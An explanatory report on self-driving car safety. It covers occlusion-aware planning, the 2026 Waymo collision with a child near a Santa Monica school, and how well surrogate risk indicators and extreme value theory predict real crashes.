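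Developers can train a model to make its reasons and actions agree. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for good reasons, the reasons' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85. ORION's results show that agreement doesn't prove the reason caused the action. It can still be worth checking agreement while the car is driving, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes, because if the text calls for a stop and the path continues, at least one of them is wrong.

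### Combining learned judgement with explicit rules

Ullrich and colleagues conclude that driving systems have to move beyond "if this, then that" rules because real streets are so varied, which is the main argument for learned judgement. The main argument for explicit rules is that engineers can inspect them, test them and change one without retraining a network. A model's written reasons don't provide these benefits if those reasons have little effect on what the car does.

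Companies disagree about how much to rely on machine learning. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are each developing a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo says it tried the same approach, but the results did not meet its safety standard at the scale on which it operates. Waymo and its competitors all have a commercial interest in defending their own approaches.

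One way to combine learned models with fixed rules is to let the model interpret the scene and a rule choose the response. For example, if the model estimates that a school bus is loading, a fixed rule keeps the car stopped. Engineers can then test the rule separately, but the car will still drive on if the model fails to recognise that the bus is loading. Waymo's school bus recall shows that such a rule must clearly take priority over the system's other inferences.

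Another option is to let the language model make the car more cautious but never less. If the model's output wrongly described the road as clear, it could not cancel braking for a pedestrian detected by another part of the system. The car could still slow down for an animal that isn't there, so the software should brake hard in response to the model's output only when other sensors support it.

Caution is sometimes the wrong response. A police officer may wave the car through a red light, or an ambulance may need it to move out of the way. A language model that could only make the car more cautious might recognise either situation and still leave the car blocking the road. To let the car move, developers would have to allow the model to override a rule, and they would have to decide how much evidence to require before it does.

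## How does a car allow for people and vehicles it cannot see?

On a street lined with parked cars, the pedestrian most at risk may be one the self-driving car has not detected. Occlusion happens when an object blocks a sensor's view of whatever is behind it. The planning software can respond in three main ways. It can assume that someone is there and drive slowly enough to stop, estimate from the surroundings how likely that is, or infer from other drivers' behavior whether someone is there.

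*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions in which something blocked a driverless Waymo car's view. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a passenger car in October 2023 and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. In Phoenix in April 2024, an SUV stopped in the next lane hid a vehicle turning left. Waymo reported only minor injuries.

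### Empty space and unseen space

Driving software often divides the ground around the car into a grid of small cells. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) uses cells one metre square. A cell gets a value of 1 if the sensors detect something in it, 0 if they detect that it is empty, and 0.5 if an object blocks their view of it. Robotics software commonly treats every unseen cell as empty, which can be dangerous, or as occupied, which can leave a robot unable to move.

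The value 0.5 means only that the car has no information about the cell, not that half of all unseen cells are occupied. The accuracy figures that Itkina and colleagues published for a busy intersection imply that only 1–2% of the hidden cells they scored were occupied.

Earlier observations can narrow down where a hidden road user could be. If the car's sensors showed half a second ago that a gap between two parked vans was empty, and nobody nearby can run faster than 3 metres per second, anyone now in the gap can be at most 1.5 metres inside it. Nyberg and colleagues' planner tracks hidden road users' possible positions in this way, which lets the car drive less cautiously than it could without using earlier observations.

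### Driving slowly enough to stop

The most cautious method places an imaginary road user at the worst possible position, usually just out of view, and limits the car's speed so that it could still stop. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay τ before it starts braking and a steady deceleration b, needs a distance of

D = vτ + v²/(2b).

With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the results are:

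| Speed | Distance to stop | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 2.8 m | 0.9 s |
| 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 5.2 m | 1.3 s |
| 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 6.4 m | 1.4 s |
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 12.3 m | 1.9 s |

If a child appears 2.8 metres ahead, a car travelling at 10 mph can stop just in time, but at 17 mph it covers most of that distance before its brakes take effect and hits the child at about 16 mph.

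Solving the formula for v gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within a distance D:

v = √(b²τ² + 2bD) − bτ.

If the nearest place where someone could appear is 5 metres ahead, the limit is 6.5 metres per second, or about 15 mph.

Nyberg and colleagues tested a planner of this kind in a simulated drive over the crest of a hill. The distance the car could see shrank from 50 metres to 15. The car needed 25.5 metres to stop from its target speed of 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 m/s². They ran each of three planners twice, once with an empty road beyond the crest and once with a stationary vehicle there.

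The first planner considered only what the car could see and could not stop in time for the hidden vehicle. The second had a safety filter, which checked each plan against possible hidden vehicles and took over if the plan was unsafe. It stopped just in time, but when the road was empty it still braked hard, then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The third planner accepted a plan only if the car could still brake safely at the end of each stage, whatever came into view. It slowed before the crest, stopped for the hidden vehicle, and never needed emergency braking on the empty road.

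The third planner avoids the filter's worst side effect, sudden braking for nothing, which can itself cause crashes, as Zoox's cars showed. But the test covered only one lane and one hill, and it assumed that the car perfectly detected everything in its line of sight. The safety guarantee also applies only to hidden road users who behave within the limits the planner assumes, including traffic rules, and a child running into the road may not.

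*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that plans for unseen vehicles at intersections. The software calculates everywhere that imaginary "phantom vehicles" could reach and uses the result to set the car's speed limits. It plans one path for making progress and another as a fallback. The researchers report that it improved both safety and travel time.

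Allowing for every possible pedestrian can make a car almost useless. Suppose a car passes one metre from a row of parked cars, and a child might run out at 3 metres per second. The child would reach the car's path a third of a second after appearing, barely longer than the car's 0.3-second delay. To be sure of not hitting the child head-on, the car must be able either to stop short or to get its front past before the child arrives. If the child takes T seconds to reach the car's path, this requires

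v ≤ 2b(T − τ),

which here is about 0.5 metres per second, or 1 mph. The car would take three and a half minutes to pass a 100-metre row of parked cars, compared with 13 seconds at 17 mph.

Moving one metre further from the parked cars doubles T and raises the limit to about 11 mph, so changing position in the road can help much more than slowing down. But many streets don't have a metre to spare, and a child could still run into the side of the car.

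### Estimating who might be hidden

Human drivers slow down beside parked cars where someone seems more likely to run out. They don't slow to 1 mph beside every one, because nobody is about to run out from behind most of them. A driving system can also estimate this likelihood from context, such as a school on the map, the time of day, or children already visible on the pavement.

Suppose that on an ordinary street, someone steps out unexpectedly from 1 in 100,000 of the gaps between parked cars as a car approaches, and that near a school at drop-off time the figure is 1 in 1,000. For a car passing 20 gaps, the chance that someone steps out is 0.02% on the ordinary street and 2% near the school. Slowing from 17 to 10 mph for 100 metres adds about nine seconds to the trip. That delay is worth accepting to protect against a 2% chance of a child running out, but slowing this much on every street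 would increase driving time by more than half.

*Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a method that estimates where pedestrians may emerge from behind parked cars, calculates the risk, and passes the result to the software that controls the car. The researchers developed it in a simulation with parked cars placed at random along both sides of a road. They drew the pedestrians' speeds from a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.6. Fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians would move faster than 3 metres per second, so the simulation contains very few people moving as fast as a running child.

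A simpler use of context is to decide in advance where hidden pedestrians could come from. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) tested this in a simulation of a pedestrian walking out from between two parked cars. A car whose planner tracked the hidden area detected the pedestrian 6.5 metres away, stopped, and let the pedestrian cross. A car whose planner ignored the hidden area was still at its initial speed when it detected the pedestrian 5 metres away. It swerved and missed the pedestrian by 0.3 metres, without allowing for anyone else who might follow.

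This result favours the first planner, but the researchers had told it that pedestrians could emerge from that gap. The pedestrian also walked at only 0.84 metres per second, little more than half the average speed in the 2021 simulation. A faster pedestrian would have left both planners less time.

The main weakness of using context is that the probabilities are hard to check. A car that passes a gap without incident usually can't find out whether someone was standing there. It could count how often people emerge, but they do so so rarely that reliable figures for a particular street and time of day would take a very large number of trips. The estimate can also be wrong when the risk is high. If the map is missing a school, or the software has the wrong holiday dates, the car will drive at its normal speed past children it cannot see.

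### Using other drivers as sensors

A driver in the next lane may see a pedestrian who is hidden from the self-driving car. If that driver brakes for no visible reason, the braking is evidence that someone is there. *People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method for filling in the hidden parts of a car's map.

Five people in a driving simulator drove towards a crosswalk about 1,440 times in total, at 10 to 15 mph. In half of the trials, a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop. The software grouped the drivers' movements into ten typical patterns of speed, acceleration and distance from the crosswalk. It then learned how often each pattern occurred when a given cell of the map was occupied, and used Bayes' rule to infer the probability that the cell was occupied from a driver's movements.

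The researchers compared the resulting maps with the true positions, using a score where lower is better. The average score was 0.17 when the maps used the drivers' behaviour and 1.09 when they didn't. By the end of each trial the gap had narrowed, with scores of 0.29 and 0.38 respectively.

They also tested the method on real video from the JAAD dataset. Its clips come from cameras inside cars, so they treated the recording car as the one that would block a following car's view. They measured how much probability the method assigned to the pedestrian's true position.

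| What the driver was doing | Probability at the true position |
|---|---|
| Not taken into account | 0.064 |
| Driving fast | 0.002 |
| Driving slowly | 0.027 |
| Accelerating | 0.067 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Stopped | 0.257 |

The estimate was four times better when the driver stopped, but about 30 times worse when the driver kept going fast, because the method inferred that the pedestrian was probably somewhere else. Afolabi and colleagues note that the data contained few examples of steady driving, and that a driver's constant speed reveals little about hidden obstacles. The test also used only cases with a pedestrian, so it shows how well the method locates someone but not how well it detects whether anyone is there.

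A driver moving at a constant speed may have an open road ahead or may be following other traffic. To handle this ambiguity, Itkina and colleagues use a neural network that takes one second of a driver's movements and gives several possible maps of the area ahead of that driver, each with a probability. The software then combines the maps from all visible drivers using Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes conflicting evidence from missing evidence.

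With their settings, if two drivers' behaviour each suggests an 80% chance that a cell is occupied, the combined estimate is about 92%. If one driver's behaviour suggests 80% and the other's 20%, the estimate is 50%, the same as for a cell with no evidence. The theory can also be used to calculate how much of the estimate rests on no evidence, which is less than 1% for the two conflicting drivers and 100% for the unknown cell. A planner could use this figure to tell whether a 50% estimate comes from conflicting evidence or a lack of it.

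The calculation assumes that each driver is an independent source of evidence. In one of the paper's examples, four drivers have stopped and the software correctly infers a hidden vehicle. But in a queue, the first driver may have stopped because of something ahead, while the others stopped only because the car in front of them did. Counting each as separate evidence would make the software overconfident.

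Itkina and colleagues tested the method on recordings of a real intersection without traffic lights. A view from above supplied the ground truth.

| Hidden cells classified correctly | Afolabi's method | Itkina's method |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Empty cells | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Occupied cells | 83.4% | 66.0% |

The newer method scores better overall but recognises fewer of the occupied cells, which matter most for avoiding a collision. Because only 1–2% of the cells were occupied, the overall score mostly measures how well a method recognises empty ones. Software that labelled every hidden cell empty would score at least 98% and never detect anyone. The newer method also did better on another measure, which compares the general layout of the map and gives credit for close matches.

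These results make other drivers' behaviour a useful reason to slow down but a poor reason to speed up. Sudden braking beside a crosswalk is worth responding to even if the cause turns out to be harmless, but a driver who keeps going may not have noticed a pedestrian either.

### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video from the car and a school security camera.

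The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last vehicle on the side away from the Waymo car, went round the front, and crossed quickly between that vehicle and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight, after she had crossed most of its width from the left. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

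The speed limit there was 25 mph. The street was still a school zone, but a stricter 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's reference driver model, which calculates how a careful human would have responded, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the modeled driver would have, since energy depends on the square of speed. The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

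On January 28, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether a Waymo car that struck a child exercised "appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians around (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools and what the car did after the collision.

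### Reaction and approach speed

Waymo's comparison covers what happened after the girl came into view, while NHTSA is also asking about the seconds before. A car can react faster than any human and still have been going too fast for the street. Waymo's comparison can't show whether this car was, because it apparently assumes the human driver would also have been going 17 mph.

Judging by Waymo's figures, the car would have stopped in time if it had been traveling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just passed. This assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance and that the car braked just as hard after the same delay. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, and stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 15² = 225.

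The stopping-distance formula also gives a rough estimate of how a human driver would have done. If the car had a delay of 0.3 seconds and braked at 7 m/s², it was about 5.9 metres from the point of impact when the girl appeared. A human who braked equally hard after a delay of 0.6 seconds would have hit her at 14 mph. With that delay, the human would have stopped in time from 13 mph or less, but at the 25 mph limit would have hit her before starting to brake. These figures are only illustrative because the actual delay, braking and distance are not public.

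The comparison with a human driver therefore depends heavily on how fast the human would have been driving. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit in school zones, while many people don't, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. His point is fair, but a careful parent driving past the same queue might well have gone slower than 17 mph.

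The car had unusually good contextual evidence that a child might appear. It had just stopped at the school, it was drop-off time, and it was passing a line of cars that children could get out of. Other drivers' behaviour would have helped much less, because the queue would have been stationary at the stop sign anyway. A planner that allowed for a child in every gap would have slowed down, though perhaps to a speed Waymo would consider impractical.

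It is not publicly known how the software used this evidence. NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones and chooses speeds for them, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but none of the answers.

Neither federal investigation appears to have concluded. The NTSB's preliminary account, released on March 3, 2026, lists all aspects of the crash as under investigation and gives no probable cause. On November 9, a Reuters story in Claims Journal mentioned NHTSA's investigation but reported no outcome.

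## Do risk indicators predict real crashes?

Crashes are too rare for engineers to measure risk by counting them, so they use risk indicators, but the same rarity makes the indicators hard to check. Even a correctly calculated time-to-collision (TTC) can be a poor measure of the chance of a crash. Whether TTC reflects that chance is a question of construct validity, the degree to which an indicator measures what it is meant to measure. In *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) describe a valid risk indicator as one that comes close to the actual probability and severity of an accident.

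### Three tests of validity

Researchers can test a risk indicator in three ways.

| Question | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Does the indicator show more danger before crashes? | The moments before a crash and ordinary moments |
| Do places with more conflicts have more crashes? | Conflict counts and crash records from many places |
| Does lowering the indicator lower crashes? | Both counts, before and after a change |

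An indicator can warn of every crash and still misjudge which places are more dangerous. Suppose time to collision (TTC) drops sharply before each crash at two junctions. The busy junction has 1,000 conflicts a day between alert commuters, and one in a million ends in a crash. At the quiet junction, a wall hides drivers from each other. It has 100 conflicts a day, and one in 50,000 ends in a crash. Over ten years the busy junction has about four crashes and the quiet one about seven, so ranking them by number of conflicts would wrongly make the busy one look more dangerous.

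An indicator that correctly ranks roads by crash risk can still be a poor target to optimize. For example, drivers may brake hard more often on roads with more crashes, but a manufacturer that weakened its cars' brakes would reduce hard braking and cause more crashes.

### Warnings before crashes

Time to collision (TTC) drops before almost any crash, because it reaches zero when two cars touch. So its predictive value depends on how often it also drops without a crash. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and concludes that such indicators can rank encounters by severity but can't reliably measure absolute risk.

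*Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) compared six indicators, including TTC and required deceleration, on 85 rear-end events from the 100-Car study, only one of which was a crash. The researchers used the braking records to classify 28 events as high risk, in which drivers braked harder and more suddenly, and the other 57 as lower risk. They then set each indicator's threshold so that it flagged all 28 high-risk events.

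At those thresholds, the indicators also flagged between 50 and 55 of the 57 lower-risk events. About 36% of TTC's alarms were correct, compared with 33% if every event had triggered an alarm. In one high-risk event, two fast cars were travelling at almost the same speed, the situation in which TTC works worst. Detecting that event required raising the TTC threshold to 4.5 seconds.

These figures make the indicators look worse than they would in ordinary traffic, because even the lower-risk events were near-crashes. A bigger problem is that Lu and colleagues defined high risk by how the driver braked, so the test measures how well an indicator matches drivers' responses. They also left out events in which the driver had no clear reaction, which excludes drivers who never noticed the danger.

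Researchers can also compare an indicator with people's judgements. Neurohr and colleagues describe a test in which an expert had labelled variations of a single traffic scenario as critical or uncritical. With a threshold of 0.24 seconds, TTC identified 71% of the critical cases and correctly classified 94% of the uncritical ones. The threshold in the 100-Car comparison was nearly 20 times as long. Each threshold suited its own data, and neither threshold came from crash records.

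The test of the learned measure GSSM was much larger, but it also relied mostly on near-crashes. Results from near-crashes apply to crashes only if crashes start in the same way. If drivers brake late in most near-crashes but don't brake at all in most crashes, an indicator could be good at detecting near-crashes but poor at detecting crashes.

### Conflicts and crashes across places

The 2018 review *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* examined how well researchers had validated the indicators used in roadside studies. According to the review, an ideal indicator would reflect how close the road users came, whether they could still take evasive action, and how badly someone would be hurt in a collision. No existing indicator seemed to capture all three.

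All five studies of indicators based on TTC found a strong correlation between conflicts and accidents. Most studies of post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, also found a correlation. One study of pedestrians found no correlation between its version of PET and accidents, and the researcher dropped that version. The review found no validation studies for indicators based on deceleration.

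The studies are hard to combine because they used different statistical methods and observed different numbers of places for different lengths of time. Few provide much information about pedestrians and cyclists. In two of the five time-to-collision studies, only 4.6% of the conflicts involved them.

A newer study, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), covers far more places. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, compared police-reported crashes with hard braking by cars connected to Android Auto, Google's in-car software, on stretches of road in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches as reported crashes did, so it could provide information about roads where crash records give almost none.

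Stretches with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile in both states, even after accounting for traffic volume, road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps, but the link was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, ten times as much hard braking goes with about 70% more crashes in Virginia, but only 5% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but a formula fitted in one state would give badly wrong crash rates in the other.

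The study also compared braking in September 2025 with crashes from the previous ten years. This comparison can identify persistently dangerous roads, but it can't show that hard braking rises before crashes do, as a "leading" indicator should.

### Extrapolating from close encounters to contact

A correlation doesn't give the number of crashes to expect, so researchers use extreme value theory to estimate it from conflicts alone. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists three advantages over simply counting conflicts: researchers don't have to assume that a fixed share of conflicts end in a crash, they need no accident data, and the measure of closeness defines precisely what counts as a conflict.

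In the most common version, researchers do the following:

1. They record the lowest TTC in each encounter.
2. They keep only the encounters below a threshold, u.
3. They fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to how far below the threshold these encounters fall.
4. They extend the curve to a TTC of zero, which means contact.

The probability that an encounter below the threshold ends in a crash is then

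p = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale, σ, describes how quickly encounters become rarer just below the threshold. The shape, ξ, describes how that rate changes closer to contact. If ξ is negative, the curve has an endpoint, and the model gives zero probability to any encounter beyond it.

Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds and the scale is 0.3 seconds, so u/σ is 5. With a shape of −0.10, the crash probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. With a shape of −0.15, it is 0.25^6.67, or about 1 in 10,000. With a shape of −0.20, the curve ends exactly at contact, so the estimated probability is zero.

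The table shows how many of 10,000 encounters below 1.5 seconds would fall below lower values.

| TTC below | Shape −0.10 | Shape −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1,615 | 1,469 |
| 0.5 s | 173 | 98 |
| 0.2 s | 34 | 9 |
| 0 s (crash) | 10 | 1 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart above one second, where most of the data lie. Very close encounters are the most informative, but they are rare. In 1,000 encounters, about 17 would fall below half a second under one curve and 10 under the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

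Fitting the curve to all the encounters uses the data better. The typical error in the shape is then about (1 + ξ)/√n for n independent encounters. With 300 encounters, the error is 0.05, as large as the difference between the two shapes. Halving it takes about 1,200 encounters, or about seven months of recording at a junction with 2,000 such encounters a year.

Crash records would also help determine the shape, although the method is meant to avoid waiting for crashes. Over three years, the same junction would have about six crashes if the shape were −0.10 and probably one or none if it were −0.15.

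### What can distort the estimate

Small measurement errors matter a great deal near contact. If tracking software records every car as slightly too short, it may overestimate each TTC by 0.2 seconds, so the cars actually touch when the measured TTC is still 0.2 seconds. With this error, the true number of crashes would be 34 where the table's estimate is 10, and 9 where the estimate is 1.

The threshold can also bias the result. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, explain that including too many ordinary encounters distorts the curve, while keeping too few encounters makes the estimate erratic. Researchers often set the threshold where a graph becomes straight, or take the most extreme 5%, 10% or 12% of the data. Yue and colleagues instead fit one distribution to ordinary conflicts and another to extreme ones,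 and estimate from the data where the two meet. Their method gave better crash estimates than the usual ones at three junctions in Surrey, Canada.

The main assumption is that the pattern in close encounters continues smoothly down to contact, and more data and a better threshold don't remove it. Most drivers in close encounters notice the danger and brake. If one driver in 5,000 is asleep, the encounters involving sleeping drivers follow a different pattern and may be too few to affect the fitted curve, even though these drivers could cause most of the crashes.

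### A test at five junctions

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) used extreme value theory to estimate crash frequency from conflicts in simulated traffic, then compared the estimates with police records at five junctions in Leeds, England. One simulation used a standard set of driving rules, and the other used a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. The researchers ran each simulation five times per junction, for an hour each time.

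The rule-based simulation gave no useful estimates. Its lowest time-to-collision (TTC) values fell into separate clumps, and the fitted curves were either invalid or predicted no crashes. Unlike in earlier studies, the researchers had not adjusted the simulation's rules to match the junctions being studied.

The trained network did much better. When the researchers averaged the estimates from its five runs, the result for each of the five junctions fell within the range consistent with that junction's crash record. But those ranges are wide, because the junctions had only 17 crashes in total over three years. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five ranges.

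The estimates were also unstable. For one junction, averaging the runs gave 1.79 crashes a year, while combining their data before fitting the curve gave 0.01. Police recorded one a year. The combined fit had a threshold of 1.4 seconds, a scale of 0.40 and a shape of −0.28, so the curve ended only about 0.03 seconds beyond contact. Changing the shape to −0.25 would have made the crash probability nearly 300 times higher.

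The trained network also produced crashes, but counting them gave a far worse estimate of the crash rate. At one junction, this method gave 47,304 crashes a year, compared with 2.67 in the records. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned from many conflicts but hardly any crashes, so its conflicts could look realistic even though its crashes did not.

### Causes and coincidences

Busy roads have more conflicts and more crashes, so the two counts would rise together even if counting conflicts added nothing to predictions of danger based on traffic alone. Traffic volume is a confounder, a common cause of both. In *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022), Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center and its partners try to separate such correlations from causes. They start by drawing a diagram in which arrows show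 which factors might directly influence others. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption because it rules out a direct influence.

The main example is poor grip between tyres and road. Rain reduces both grip and visibility, so in a simple comparison, danger caused by poor visibility can appear to come from poor grip. Suppose it rains on 20% of trips, and grip is poor on 80% of the rainy trips and 5% of the dry ones. The table gives invented figures for the share of trips with a dangerous moment.

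| Weather | Poor grip | Normal grip |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3% | 2% |
| Dry | 2% | 1% |

Most trips with poor grip are in the rain, so 2.8% of them include a dangerous moment, compared with 1.05% of trips with normal grip. To estimate what grip itself does, researchers weight each row by how common that weather is on all trips:

P(danger if grip were g) = Σ P(danger | g, weather) × P(weather).

This gives 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.2% for poor grip and 1.2% for normal grip. The effect is 1 percentage point, not 1.75.

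Drivers slow down when they notice ice, so speed is partly a result of poor grip. Adjusting for speed would therefore hide part of the effect of poor grip on crashes. The calculation also fails if nobody has measured an important confounder. A randomised experiment would avoid this problem, but researchers can't deliberately create black ice on public roads.

Real risk factors overlap in the same way. Neurohr and colleagues found that blocked views, crossing paths and right-of-way violations tended to occur together in a German accident database, with pairwise correlations of 0.25 to 0.35. A study of blocked views alone could wrongly attribute to them crashes caused by right-of-way violations.

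Koopmann and colleagues measure danger with indicators that compare the braking and steering a car needs with what it can achieve. Even a correct causal estimate therefore shows only an effect on an indicator, and separate evidence is needed to link that indicator to crashes. Their example is a rule that a car must always stay 5 metres from other road users. The rule would improve the average indicator values, but it wouldn't stop a car skidding on an empty icy road.

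### Does lowering the indicator lower crashes?

The most direct evidence would come from changing a road or a car, then counting both conflicts and crashes. Sacchi, Sayed and de Leur made a before-and-after comparison of this kind, according to the 2018 review. Yue and colleagues mention another, in which researchers evaluated longer left-turn lanes with extreme value theory and with collision data. Such studies test particular road changes, so even a good match between the conflict and crash results wouldn't show that every way of lowering an indicator prevents crashes.

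Studies that count crashes also need many sites. If a change cuts crashes by 30% at a junction that averages four a year, the three-year total would fall from about 12 to about 8, a drop that often happens by chance. Researchers would need around a dozen such junctions, with three years of records from both before and after the change, to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

By 2023, the German project had a method for deriving safety rules from its causal diagrams and checking whether those rules reduce measured danger. Neurohr and colleagues report that the method remained theoretical because they lacked the resources to carry it out.

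### From human drivers to self-driving cars

Many thresholds assume a human reaction time. *A Short-Term Storytelling Framework for Understanding Surrogate Safety Measures* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind ten common indicators, including a version of required deceleration that allows for a delay before braking:

a = Δv / (2(TTC − R)),

where Δv is the closing speed and R the reaction time. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second and a TTC of 1.5 seconds, a driver who reacts in one second must brake at 5 m/s². A driving system that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs only 2.1 m/s². An alarm set at 4 m/s² should go off for the human but not for the system.

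A fixed threshold for following distance also fails to account for reaction time. Suppose a car follows another at 20 metres per second with a gap of 12 metres, or 0.6 seconds, and the leader brakes hard. If both cars slow at the same rate, a self-driving system with a 0.3-second delay stops with 6 metres to spare, but a human driver with a one-second delay hits the leader. A headway threshold of 0.9 seconds would classify both cases as equally dangerous.

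In *Application of surrogate safety measures in higher levels of automated vehicles*, Tafidis and Pirdavani (2023) reviewed 17 simulation studies that used 11 indicators. They judge the indicators suitable for comparing the relative safety of automated cars, but warn that short headways and fast reactions may cause false alarms. They also note that nobody could validate the indicators against historical crash records. Simulated cars keep whatever gaps researchers program, so these studies are weak evidence of how real self-driving cars behave.

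The case for applying risk indicators from human driving to self-driving cars is strongest where the indicators rest on physics. A car that needs more braking than the road's grip allows can't stop in time, whoever is driving. Where an indicator includes a human reaction time, engineers can replace it with the system's own. But they have to keep the human value when estimating the risk of being hit from behind, because the driver behind is usually human.

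Even with new reaction times, a larger problem remains: self-driving cars may crash in a different share of conflicts than human drivers do. Human crashes often involve inattention or a misjudged gap. A driving system doesn't get distracted, but it can lose track of a pedestrian, as Uber's software did in Tempe. If self-driving cars fail in different ways, a crash rate per conflict estimated from human driving could be too high or too low for them.

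Extreme value theory is particularly vulnerable to rare failures that are missing from the data. Suppose a driving system always brakes early enough to keep time to collision (TTC) above one second, except in one encounter in 100,000, when it fails to detect the other vehicle. A curve fitted to a few thousand ordinary encounters would probably end near one second and predict no crashes, because those encounters don't include the detection failure that creates the risk.

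Self-driving cars collect the data needed for a better test. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) describes research by Anis and colleagues that estimated crash risk from these cars' sensor data on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The research shows that estimating crash risk this way is practical on real streets, but not that thresholds tuned on human drivers suit self-driving cars. To test that, operators would have to count their own cars' conflicts and crashes, and check whether the cars and places with more conflicts also have more crashes.

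## What goes wrong when indirect estimates are used to show that a system is safe?

Nobody has yet shown that risk indicators tuned on human drivers predict the crashes of self-driving cars, but developers and regulators already use these indicators to judge whether a driving system is safe enough. One reason they do so is that proving safety by test driving alone would take billions of kilometres, according to *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Developers instead write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

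### Where indicators enter a safety case

SUNRISE, a research project funded by the European Union, developed a framework for producing evidence that a self-driving system is safe. Developers test the system in scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the next lane, and keep monitoring it once it is on the road. De Gelder and colleagues describe six kinds of measure for scenarios and where each one is useful.

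| Measure | What it describes | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the description contains everything a test needs | Storing scenarios, choosing between simulation and a test track |
| Criticality | How dangerous the scenario is, for example by time-to-collision (TTC) | Choosing tests, interpreting results, monitoring cars on the road |
| Coverage | How much of the system's intended operating conditions the tests include | Choosing tests, supporting the safety case, audits |
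| Diversity | How much the scenarios differ from one another | Removing near-duplicates, recognising new scenarios on the road |
| Exposure | How often the scenario occurs in traffic | Choosing representative tests, weighting results in the safety case |
| Complexity | How challenging the scenario is | Choosing tests and where to run them |

The paper states that criticality measures alone don't establish a system's overall safety. They help engineers find the scenarios worth testing, and the safety case then has to combine many results.

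A calculated crash rate can be far too low if engineers underestimate exposure, which is how often the system meets a given situation. Suppose a system meets ordinary cut-ins 100 times in 1,000 hours and crashes in 1 of every 100,000. It meets a rarer kind once in 1,000 hours and crashes in 1 of every 100. The rarer kind then causes ten times as many crashes as the ordinary kind. If it is five times as common as the engineers estimated, the total crash rate is more than four times what they calculated. One dataset that researchers have used to estimate exposure covers 6,000 km, and a recording of that size might not contain a single example of the rarer kind.

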